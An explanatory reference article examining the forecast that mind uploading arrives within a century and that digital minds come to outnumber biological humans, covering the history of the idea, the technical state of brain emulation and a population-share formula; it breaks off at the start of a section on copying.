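# Mind uploading within a century and the gradual replacement of biological humans by digital minds

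## What the claim says and where it comes from

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for scanning a person's brain in fine detail and building from the scan a computer model that behaves as the brain would have. No one has done this with a human brain, and no one is close to doing it. But some writers on the long-term future expect it within about a century, and expect the resulting minds to multiply until biological humans are a tiny part of the population. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), a blog post about artificial intelligence, predicted uploading within 100 years, a negligible remnant of flesh and blood within 200, and perhaps not much that is recognisably human within 300. The claim combines predictions about technology, economics and politics, and some of them could fail while others held.

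### The terms

An emulation is a running computer model that reproduces a brain's components and how they interact, at some chosen level of detail. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) borrowed the term from computer science and distinguished it from "simulation". Suppose a brain's state changes from moment to moment by a rule that depends on that state and on incoming signals. A second system simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same signals, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain only if its own state changes by the same rule, apart from a relabelling of the states. A program that had learned to imitate someone's letters, even convincingly, would therefore be a simulation at best.

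No model of a brain could strictly meet that definition. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error grows until the model's behaviour diverges from the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then behaves in a way the original might well have.

An upload is an emulation of a particular person's brain, with that person's memories and character. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared making an upload to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works, as long as they understand the language it was written in. For a brain, the equivalent of that language is the behaviour of small units such as neurons and synapses.

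A "digital mind" is any mind that runs on a computer. The term covers both uploads and artificial minds, which engineers build without copying a brain.

The biological share is the number of biological humans divided by the number of all persons, biological and digital. "Negligible" means one per cent or less, a threshold that a census could check. With eight billion biological humans alive, a share of one per cent would mean 792 billion digital minds. Counting them would be awkward because, as Hanson noticed early, copies made at different times would form families of near-identical people. He also noted that a rule such as one person, one vote would need rethinking. The simplest convention counts every running copy as one person, whether or not it feels anything, and leaves out stored backups.

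### Four steps

For the forecast to come true, four things have to happen:

1. Uploading works within about a century.
2. Digital minds then grow in number much faster than biological humans do.
3. Nothing stops that growth for two or three centuries.
4. The growth goes far enough that biological humans end at one per cent of all persons or less.

The claim depends heavily on what "works" means. Sandberg and Bostrom rank several criteria for success. The lowest are a list of the brain's parts and a complete scan. Next comes a model that shows generic brain activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, then one with the full human range of behaviour and learning, then one that retains most of a particular individual's memories and skills. The three highest are filling a human social role, such as a job; having the same kind of conscious experience as the original; and being a continuation of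 the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom left these three largely unexamined, as poorly understood and hard to test.

The population forecast depends on uploads being able to do human jobs, but not strictly on whether they are conscious or are the same people whose brains were scanned. People's beliefs about those two questions could still matter a great deal, because they would affect how many volunteer to be scanned. Hanson thought some people would volunteer even if the scan destroyed their brains.

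The case for rapid growth is mostly his. A copied upload needs no childhood or training, so the digital population could grow as fast as factories can make hardware. He says this requires copying to be fast, cheap and painless, and enough uploads to want copies, be able to afford them and have permission to make them. Whether anyone would pay for the copies depends on what the copies could earn.

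Hanson's argument supports the start of the expansion much better than it supports uninterrupted growth over centuries. He doubted that a ban would last, because without a world government or strong agreements between states, some country would go ahead anyway. But he also expected the age of uploads to end, either when artificial minds of human ability became affordable or when people learned to redesign brains substantially, and he found it hard to project beyond that point.

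Doubts about the four steps compound. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all four is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so a person can find every step likely and still think the conclusion is probably false. If the chance of uploading within a century is 20 per cent instead, and the others stay at 80, the total drops to about 10 per cent.

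Such a low figure for uploading would not be eccentric. The neuroscientist quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* would be "shocked" to see it work in the next 100 years, but thinks it might work in 200. This objection is more to the date than to the idea, so someone who shared it could accept the rest of the forecast but move it back a century.

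The multiplication is only a rough guide, for two reasons. First, the steps are not fully independent. A civilisation with enough computing power to run the first upload is more likely than ours to be able to run a great many, so multiplying probabilities estimated separately today would give too low an answer. Second, the product measures only the chance that uploading brings the biological share down to one per cent. Artificial minds, if they count as persons, also reduce that share, so it could reach one per cent without a single upload.

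### Three outcomes and three routes

"Biological humans become negligible" can describe different worlds. If eight billion biological people live alongside 792 billion digital minds, biological humans are one per cent of the population, but their number has not fallen. If 80 million biological people live alongside 7.92 billion digital minds, their share is also one per cent, but their number has fallen by 99 per cent. Extinction is a separate outcome, and neither of these worlds has to lead to it.

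The biological share alone does not distinguish the first two worlds, and it can stay constant while the number of biological humans collapses. If half of humanity disappeared and no digital minds existed, the share would still be 100 per cent. The blog comment about a negligible remnant could mean either a small share or a small absolute number, and people who debate it without settling which is meant are likely to be arguing about different claims.

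There are also three ways for the biological share to fall. The most familiar is conversion, in which a biological person becomes one upload. If the scan is destructive, each conversion replaces one biological person with one digital one. For conversion alone to reduce the biological share to one per cent, 99 of every 100 people would have to upload, which would require almost universal consent or a good deal of coercion.

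Copying, by contrast, duplicates an existing digital mind and requires no biological person to do anything. A few dozen willing uploads could in principle supply all 792 billion, even if everyone else refused to be uploaded and went on living as before. The forecast therefore depends mostly on copying.

The biological population could also shrink by itself, such as through low birth rates. This would not change biological humans' share of the combined population while no digital minds exist, but it would make that share fall faster once some do. Hanson would not have relied on this. In 1994 he considered Europe's declining populations a temporary aberration, because groups who value large families eventually outgrow groups who do not.

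### How the idea developed

The roboticist Hans Moravec put the modern version of the claim in evolutionary terms in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that human culture already keeps much of its information outside our genes, in libraries and computers, but still needs people to maintain it. He argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology, which he called a genetic takeover.

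Moravec (1989) also offered dates in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book. He started from the retina, the best understood large part of the nervous system, and estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the same work. Multiplying by 10,000 for the whole brain gave ten trillion instructions per second. Computing costs had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that level in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. These dates are for hardware that could run some mind of human capacity; reading a particular person's brain is a separate problem. He presented uploading as a way for people to keep up with the machines. Without it, he feared, a long life would be spent "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines".

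The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a closely related forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). According to a New Atlantis article hostile to the whole idea, he expected people to merge with their technology voluntarily, so that by 2100 there would be practically none of our kind left. On this account, the absolute number of biological humans would collapse as people converted.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson supposed that artificial intelligence would be very hard to build, so that uploads would be the first software with human-level ability, and asked what an economist would expect to follow. His main addition was a focus on copying. Uploads willing to copy themselves for low pay would come to fill most jobs, and the population would explode. He said that readers who did not want to be copied in bulk should get used to their descendants "becoming a declining fraction of total wealth and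 population". He imagined those descendants as rich but marginal, not extinct. He gave no percentage or date.

Sandberg and Bostrom added an engineering analysis in a report that grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, where neuroscientists and specialists in scanning and computing discussed what an emulation would need. They borrowed Nick Szabo's idea of a "falsifiable design", under which anyone who proposes an untested technology must also list its unproven assumptions and the experiments that could test them. One such assumption is that an emulation can leave out the brain's workings below some level of detail. They wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. The workshop deliberately avoided economic and social consequences, so the report addresses whether uploading can work and hardly covers what would happen to the population afterwards.

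In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expanded his essay into a detailed picture of a society of emulations, or "ems", that arrives within roughly the next century and in which ems soon outnumber biological humans. Its economy might double every month, and a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human. The era might therefore last only a year or two by the calendar but feel like millennia to the ems. If anything like that is right, two or three centuries is far more time than the population change would need, and is also enough for something else to replace the ems.

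### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky makes the broadest recent statement of the claim in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). He draws on *The Age of Em* but thinks it overly specific, and does not expect a real digital world to have much in common with it. In the central case, his "digital people" are computer simulations of people like us, perhaps made by uploading. He also allows for quite different beings that could still count as humanity's descendants. He mostly assumes that digital people are conscious, have human rights and can do most of what humans do. He says that with the right technology, "humans as we know them" would no longer be the main force.

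Karnofsky is mainly interested in what follows once minds can be duplicated and their surroundings controlled. He considers escaping death, the focus of popular treatments, minor by comparison. A digital person could make hundreds of temporary copies, set them to try different approaches to a problem, keep the most successful one and copy that. This could push economic growth beyond anything in history. Copying would also transform the study of human behaviour. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy practise it for several years at high speed, then compare the copy with themselves.

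Whoever runs a virtual environment could free its inhabitants from disease and violence, or could hold almost unlimited power over them. A ruler might program the environment to reset itself whenever somebody else was about to take office. Karnofsky calls this lock-in, and adds that a wiser society could use the same kind of programming to protect basic rights permanently. Digital people could also live anywhere that computers run, so they could settle space far more easily than biological humans and grow to a very large population.

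Karnofsky also reverses Hanson's order of events. Hanson's scenario depended on artificial intelligence arriving slowly, while Karnofsky argues that advances in AI this century could bring digital people about quickly. Whether a group is "the main force" depends on its influence, which can't be determined from its numbers alone. A group could be one per cent of all persons and own most of the wealth, or be a majority and decide very little.

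### Forecast and judgement

Whether mind uploading and gradual replacement will happen is a separate question from whether they would be good, so a person can consistently think the outcome is probable and dreadful. Brain-scanning results, growth rates and the likely behaviour of governments are evidence about whether it will happen. Whether it would be good depends on what makes a life or a civilisation worth having, and on whether gradual replacement would count as a loss.

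Writers on the subject do not always separate predictions from value judgments. In one essay, Hanson both predicts that wages will fall and advises societies to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, because total wealth would rise. Karnofsky separates the two more clearly, describing the effects before evaluating them. He concludes that a digital future could be very good or very bad, and that how it begins might irreversibly determine which.

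What people think of the change will affect whether it happens. Hanson expected a fierce reaction to wage competition from "machine-people" with strange values, and calls to forbid uploading or copying. He thought a ban in one country would only delay the change. A ban that most governments adopted together and enforced could keep the number of digital minds low for a long time.

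## What uploading requires and when it could arrive

To upload someone, technicians would have to preserve the brain, slice or swell it, image it in enough detail to show every synapse, and trace each neuron through the images. Modellers would then have to work out how each cell behaves, run the resulting model on a computer, and connect it to a body or a virtual world. Laboratories have done each of these steps with some piece of nervous tissue, but nobody has completed all of them for a whole animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons.

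*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical review of five species, gives the fullest account of the work required. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons, the physician who led that project, estimates how long the remaining work will take and what it will cost. He thinks a human brain could run on a computer within the next few decades, though he found the idea absurd as recently as 2023.

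How close researchers are to emulating a brain depends on the standard. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a web summary of the review, defines a "minimal" emulation as a model that covers nearly all of a brain's neurons, follows an accurate map of their synapses, distinguishes types of cell and runs on the timescale of nerve impulses. Schons also wants an emulation to include hormones and similar chemical signals, some non-neuronal cells, and connections that change with experience. He says no existing model has everything on his list. A model could meet the minimal definition and still be unable to learn, which would make it a poor candidate for an upload.

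The table shows roughly where each species stands, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Best recording of single cells | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete | About half the neurons | 136 neurons steering a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain, slowly | Individual circuits and reflexes |
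| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Large regions, with deep cells blurred | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | About a million neurons, or 1% | Small pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | About 100 neurons, during surgery | Full neuron count, guessed wiring |

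### Preserving and imaging the tissue

Technicians begin by fixing the brain, which means treating it with chemicals that hold its structure in place. This leaves dead tissue with no electrical activity, but with its cells and synapses roughly where they were. Uploading from this tissue can work only if its structure still contains what made the person who they were, including their memories.

Neuroscientists are divided on whether a brain's structure alone would be enough to emulate it. *What Are Memories Made Of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 of them. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. But their median estimate of the chance that a memory could be extracted from a static snapshot of brain structure was about 40 per cent, and their estimate for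 building a working emulation from a preserved brain was similar. These are opinions about something no one has tried, so they can't settle the matter, but they suggest that someone who puts the first step of the forecast at 80 per cent is more confident than the typical specialist.

There is no obvious way to scan a brain in enough detail for uploading without killing it. Tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish individual cells in a living mouse only to a depth of 1 or 1.5 millimetres. Magnetic resonance imaging reaches the whole brain but can't show single neurons, let alone synapses. Technicians can spend years cutting, staining and photographing dead tissue, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues consider a map of a whole mammalian brain very difficult but physically possible.

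Nearly all existing maps come from electron microscopes. Technicians cut the tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each one. The images show the shapes of cells in fine detail but reveal little about their chemistry. Two synapses that look alike can contain different receptors and so respond differently to the same signal.

Expansion microscopy gets around part of this problem. Technicians infuse the tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water so that both swell. Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, but they can show smaller structures once the tissue has swollen to sixteen times its original width. Fluorescent dyes can then mark particular proteins. One group has made more than 20 proteins visible in the same piece of mouse brain by staining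 it repeatedly.

The difficulty is scale. In one of the best demonstrations that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, at a resolution good enough for tracing. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image it at that rate. A different instrument collects data 56 times faster, but its images are currently too coarse. If engineers could combine its speed with the better resolution, 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in about a year. These instruments cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so 16,000 of them would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion, excluding staff, chemicals and buildings.

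The images also need storage. Scanning a human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would produce between 1 and 2.8 zettabytes of data, depending on the brain's size and on whether each point takes up one byte or two. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and the whole world had storage for about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Researchers have compressed brain images 128-fold without impairing the tracing that follows. That would reduce the larger figure to about 22 exabytes, or 22 million terabytes, which would be expensive for a data centre to store, but no longer unrealistically so.

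### Tracing the neurons

Software next has to turn the pictures into a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which. Its mistakes are either splits, which break one neuron into several pieces, or merges, which join pieces of different neurons into one. People then check the map and correct it, a step called proofreading.

Correcting the map of a fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, took about 33 person-years. Mammal brains are much harder because their neurons are bigger and branch more. Correcting just the nearby branches of a single large cell in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. The largest human sample, a cubic millimetre taken during epilepsy surgery, contains about 16,000 cells. Reviewers needed over 3.5 hours for each cell and had corrected 104 when the data came out.

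Proofreading 86 billion neurons at 3.5 hours each would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year, which is far too much to do by hand. The most promising development is PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research that reportedly makes proofreading 84 times faster. It proposes ways to join fragments, then uses a second network to check whether the result looks like a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the reported speedup comes from a preprint and from unusually good images. Even if it held for human tissue, the work would still take 1.8 million person-years. For a human brain, the software therefore has to become good enough that people check only a tiny sample.

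Another approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, and each cell makes a random combination of them that works as a barcode. A computer can then match two fragments of a neuron even if there is a gap between them. In a test on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But cells have to be alive to make proteins, so a person would need the treatment before they died. A leading virus for delivery through the bloodstream also reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells.

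Schons estimates that the cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 per neuron for recent work on small organisms. For rodents, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole human brain for $1 billion, the total cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

Cutting the cost per neuron from $100 to one cent would be a 10,000-fold reduction. The previous reduction was 165-fold and took nearly four decades. At that average rate, the cost would reach one cent in about 70 years, in the 2090s. This projection is crude, and it is optimistic because it starts from the price for a fly, but recent progress has been much faster than the average. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page digest of the same project, includes a projection of about $1 per neuron by 2030.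 At that price, a human connectome would cost $86 billion.

### From wiring to behaviour

A connectome shows which neurons connect to which. To simulate a brain, modellers also need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs. The best evidence on how much they can simulate from wiring alone comes from the fly.

Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly brain in 2024, with over 127,400 neurons. They treated every neuron as a leaky container. Incoming signals push its voltage V up or down, the voltage drifts back towards a resting level, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets:

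τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input

Here τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is, in effect,

W × (number of synapses) × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory)

The number of synapses comes from the connectome, and the sign comes from a prediction of which chemical the first neuron releases. W has the same value across the entire brain, and it was the only parameter the modellers adjusted. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube reached about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate.

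They then compared the model with experiments on real flies, such as switching off particular neurons or activating others with light. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions were correct, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is a striking result for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that the wiring holds most of the important information in fairly direct circuits, such as those where a taste leads to a movement.

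The model captures much less of a fly's other behaviour. Its neurons are silent until somebody stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. It leaves out gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, and nearly all of the chemical signalling that changes a fly's mood or alertness. It also doesn't learn, court with species-specific songs, remember rejection or fight over food, as flies do.

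The worm C. elegans is a counterexample to the idea that a connectome is nearly enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and still can't reproduce its full behaviour. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons and can wriggle through virtual fluid towards a chemical. Critics of brain emulation often cite this limited progress as a reason to doubt that humans could be uploaded.

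Schons answers that the problem is missing data, and that worms are unusually hard to record. The head of a crawling worm swings nearly twice its own width every second, so software loses track of the neurons. Even the best recordings cover about half of them and last only minutes. Many of the worm's neurons also don't fire impulses, and it relies heavily on chemicals that drift between cells, so a fish or a fly could be easier to model despite having hundreds of times more neurons.

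This is a fair explanation of why worm models have done poorly, but the shortage of recordings is far worse for humans. The most neurons anyone has recorded at once from a single probe in a person is about 100, for 10 or 20 minutes during brain surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect complete recordings even of a mouse brain with any technology now in sight. So modellers will have to learn from small animals how to predict what a cell does from its structure and chemistry, then apply that to large brains.

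No one yet knows how well this will work. One experiment measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by activating cells with light and watching the others. The signals often didn't go where the wiring diagram suggested, because some of them travelled outside the synapses. More detailed chemical maps might fix this, but if modellers need hundreds of kinds of molecule rather than a few, both imaging and modelling will become much more expensive. Fitting a model to recordings can also give the wrong settings, because different settings can produce the same activity and only some of them would keep behaving correctly in new conditions.

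Researchers can train a neural network to predict brain recordings directly, without modeling the underlying biology. One such network, trained on 900 minutes of activity from about 67,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, predicted the neurons' responses to films it had not been trained on. This is useful science, but the network is a simulation rather than an emulation, so there's little reason to expect it to contain the mouse's memories.

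### Why update rules are the hardest gap

Update rules describe how neurons and synapses change over time. These changes range from a synapse weakening after repeated firing, which happens in under a second, to connections strengthening over minutes or hours and new ones growing over days or weeks. Scientists understand the fast changes reasonably well, but they understand much less about the slow ones, which are involved in learning and long-term memory.

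An upload without these rules might respond sensibly for a few seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it could not learn someone's name. It also couldn't hold a job or maintain a friendship, and would therefore fail the criterion that the population forecast most depends on.

The main obstacle is that scientists can't easily observe the rules that govern how synapses change. They would want to image a synapse in fine detail, let the animal live for a day, and image it again. But the techniques that show a whole circuit at synaptic detail destroy the tissue, so each brain can be imaged only once. Cells in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but conditions there are very different from those in a brain, and a rule that fits the regular electrical pulses used in a laboratory may not fit natural activity.

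Small errors in an emulation's update rules also seem to matter more than small errors elsewhere. People can lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury and still talk and reason, yet a modest dose of a sedative can stop someone forming memories, and losing a night's sleep impairs learning. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore wake up coherent and recognisable but gradually become less like the person it came from, which a ten-minute test wouldn't catch.

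A direct solution would be to grow neurons of many types, stimulate them in known ways, stop the experiment at different times and measure what has changed. A million measurements might cost around $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. No one knows which number of measurements is closer to what modellers need. Simulating the chemistry of a synapse molecule by molecule would avoid the laboratory work, but with current methods it costs thousands of times more per measurement.

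The rules probably depend mostly on machinery that all human neurons share, with some genetic variation, and most of the differences between people's brains are probably in the wiring. If so, researchers have to work out the rules only once and could reuse them for each person with modest adjustments.

### Running the model and giving it a body

Researchers at Fudan University in China have already run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. The run covered about five minutes of simulated time, so it must have taken about ten hours.

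This model is best understood as a test of computers, not an emulation of a human brain. The modellers had no human connectome, so they estimated the connections from a magnetic resonance scan of one researcher's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. Schons says that they also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. An earlier Japanese model of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is also best understood as a test of computers. It had 68 billion neurons and ran 578 times slower than real time.

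In their web summary, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a detailed emulation would need about ten billion billion operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That speed is a million times higher than Moravec's estimate of ten trillion instructions per second, but the two aren't strictly comparable, because Moravec was trying to match what a brain can do, not to copy it cell by cell. Even the higher speed is within reach of the largest data centres, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of biological data as more serious.

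Memory determines how many chips an emulation would need. Nvidia's H100, a chip that became standard for AI work, holds 80 gigabytes, so an emulation requiring 1 to 3 petabytes would need 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Given the uncertainties, a reasonable range is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips per emulation. Changeable synapses would take more memory than fixed ones, and leaving out the weakest connections would save some.

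Emulations would also be limited in speed, at least at first. A detailed model might update every tenth of a millisecond, and thousands of chips have to exchange signals before the next update can start. With hardware like today's, a plausible upper limit is about five times human speed. Hanson's typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human, which would leave a ten-millionth of a second for each update, less than a message takes to cross a data centre's network and return. The first machines therefore would not allow a society of very fast emulations, though future hardware could change this.

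Finally, an emulated brain needs a body and an environment. Modellers have to convert light and sound into nerve signals, convert outgoing signals into movement, and perhaps supply the hormones a body would send to the brain. Good virtual bodies already exist for flies. One has 65 segments and 122 degrees of freedom in its joints, and another can walk and fly in a physics simulation that includes airflow.

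Demonstrations with these bodies can easily mislead. The flying model moves convincingly, but it contains no fly brain. It is controlled by an artificial neural network trained to copy the paths of real flies. The virtual fly that the company Eon Systems presented in 2026 calls for similar caution, because a lifelike walk doesn't show whether the brain model worked out the leg movements or only signaled a separately trained controller to start walking. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model and co-wrote their review, owns shares in Eon.

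If modellers attach a body to a simulated brain that is silent by default and can't learn, they get a fly that moves but still can't learn. More persuasive evidence would be a virtual fly that copes with situations its makers did not plan for, goes wrong in the same way as a real fly when both lose the same neurons, and behaves differently a day later because of what it has experienced. None of the fly models in the 2025 review came close to this standard.

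### A human brain, but nobody's in particular

Even a human emulation that woke up, talked and learned would probably not be an upload of any particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since modellers will have to combine data from many people because no single brain will provide enough. His dates are for these generic emulations. He considers transferring a particular person's memories and character a further and more speculative step.

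Genetically identical worms can differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, and genetically identical flies have stable individual habits, such as a preference for turning left. A model might predict flies' average behaviour very accurately and still turn right when the fly whose brain was mapped always turned left. A reasonable first test of uploading, as opposed to emulation, would be to record an animal's habits, scan its brain and check whether the emulation shares those habits. This requires recordings and wiring from the same individual, which hardly anyone has collected. The most advanced attempt combines activity from about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva with a scan of the same brain. It has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading was still under way when Schons wrote.

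The standard is much higher for humans, since an upload should remember its childhood as well as share simple habits, such as a tendency to turn left. Whether even a perfect copy would be the same person is a separate question, which arises only if the emulation copies a particular person.

The population forecast could come true even without personal uploads. If a generic emulation can learn a trade, someone could make many copies of it, and the copies would grow apart as they had different experiences. They would be digital minds, and they would reduce the biological share of the population just as uploads would. But biological humans could not join the digital population, so those who hoped to outlive their bodies would not benefit.

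### The dates

Schons expects a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he suggests the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could be ten times as high, and that the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. The longest delay would put the first human emulation in the late 2090s.

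Even the latest date in that range falls within a century, but the timeline depends heavily on successfully emulating a small brain first. If a fly emulation still fails after researchers have collected all the data they asked for, the later dates lose their basis.

The cost estimates don't quite agree either. Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by a thousand to estimate that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, which is more than the tens of billions he gives for the entire emulation. His margins are wide enough to cover the difference, but the lower figure depends on prices falling much further before work begins. The *State of Brain Emulation 2025* digest is vaguer, describing a human project of $10 billion or more that would need governments, charities and companies to collaborate on the scale of the Human Genome Project or CERN.

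The best reason to expect success within a century is that the task is finite. A brain has a fixed volume and a large but countable number of parts. Researchers have completely mapped the brains of worms and flies, and no known law of physics prevents them from mapping something bigger. The price of mapping has fallen for decades. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Three years later Schons thought expansion microscopy, barcodes and AI tracing might make it possible in five years for $100 million. He may be too hopeful, but the field is moving quickly if someone can seriously make such a revision.

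This argument is strongest for the connectome and weaker for everything else needed to turn a connectome into a mind, because no one can say how much of that work is left. Cost curves don't help if researchers don't know what to measure. A team might spend billions of dollars scanning a human brain and discover only after the brain was destroyed that it should have been stained for another protein. Teams will reasonably want to practise on many mice first, and each attempt takes months of laboratory work.

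The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and perhaps 5,000 including related areas. According to the digest, worldwide funding for basic neuroscience has been roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, mostly in small academic grants, and emulation receives only a fraction of that. Even a flagship project, the $33 million Harvard-led effort to map part of a mouse's brain, seems to have run into trouble when American funding priorities changed in early 2025, although the technical work apparently continued.

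The field's small size makes the late 2040s look unlikely, because current spending won't lead to a project costing tens of billions. But it also means that nobody has tried very hard yet. A successful mouse emulation could bring in far more money, and a century leaves time for that. A generic human emulation by the early 2120s seems more likely than not if emulations of small brains work in the next decade or two. A faithful upload of a particular person by then is much less certain, because it also needs accurate update rules and individual memories that survive preservation. The neuroscientist quoted on Slashdot is more pessimistic than Schons, but they may disagree partly because they have different achievements in mind.

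### How much AI could speed it up

All of this changes if AI takes over the research. AI already does most of the tracing, and better systems could design experiments, write the modelling software and look for links between a cell's structure and its behaviour. Karnofsky's expectation that digital people could arrive this century depends on this kind of help.

Schons doubts that the gains would multiply through the whole process. Emulation has dozens of interdependent steps. Many involve handling wet tissue at a speed limited by chemistry, so researchers would still have to wait for these steps even if the thinking were instantaneous.

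Uploading would take time even if AI able to do any intellectual work appeared tomorrow and its owners made it a priority. Proofreading would soon cost almost nothing, but the AI would still have to learn the update rules, and neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. The AI would then have to test the method on at least one whole mouse brain before it could sensibly risk a human one.

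To scan a human brain, a laboratory might divide it into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block would need four or five days of processing, most of it spent waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in. The laboratory could process many blocks at once but couldn't speed up each one much, so preparing the whole brain would take at least several weeks. More microscopes could speed up the imaging, but finishing it in three months would require about 64,000 of the fast instruments described earlier, and the world now makes only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year.

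If everything worked the first time, and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment to run as much as possible in parallel, the sequence might take six months. It would more likely take over a year, and perhaps much longer. A cautious team would add a monkey stage between the mouse and the human. Checking for slow drift also takes time. If an emulation runs at no more than five times normal speed, it takes at least a year to find out how it behaves after five years.

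A very capable AI might find a better way to scan a brain. The method would have to pick out details about 15 nanometres across throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue and extract petabytes of useful information. This looks especially hard in a living brain, because every known signal that could carry that much data out of the skull would either be too blurred or damage the tissue. A method nobody has thought of may still be possible, but there is no particular reason to count on one.

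For a forecast about the next century, the difference between six months and several years hardly matters. If AI of this ability arrives in the coming decades, it could remove most of the technical doubt about whether uploading can work by the early 2120s, unless preserved brains don't contain the necessary information. People would still have to choose to do it. Hanson assumed that uploads would come before human-level AI because artificial intelligence was so difficult. On Schons's dates, that would happen only if AI remained below human ability for at least another twenty years, and probably for much longer. Otherwise, artificial minds will already exist when the first upload is made, and people will have made it for some reason other than a shortage of intelligent labour.

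## How the biological share of the population could fall to one per cent

When the first upload starts running, almost the whole population will still be biological. How long that lasts depends on how fast the number of digital minds grows compared with the number of biological humans. Simple arithmetic rules out some versions of the forecast.

### The formula

Call the number of biological humans B and the number of digital minds D. If each population grows at a constant rate, the biological share after t years is

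share = 1 / (1 + (D₀/B₀) × e^((d − b)t))

B₀ and D₀ are the sizes of the two populations at the start, and b and d are their yearly growth rates as decimals. Growth of 7 per cent is 0.07, and a shrinking population has a negative rate. The number e, about 2.718, appears because growth compounds continuously, so a rate of 10 per cent adds about 10.5 per cent over a year.

The formula follows from the definition of the share, B / (B + D). After t years, B is B₀e^(bt) and D is D₀e^(dt), and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by B gives the expression above. The share depends on the growth rates only through their difference, so a biological population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year instead of staying constant has the same effect on the share as a digital population that grows one percentage point faster.

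The share is one per cent when there are 99 digital minds for each biological human. Solving for the time at which this happens gives

t = ln(99 × B₀/D₀) / (d − b)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The worked examples below are this reference's own illustrations. They use round numbers to show how the share behaves, and none of them is a forecast.

### Copying

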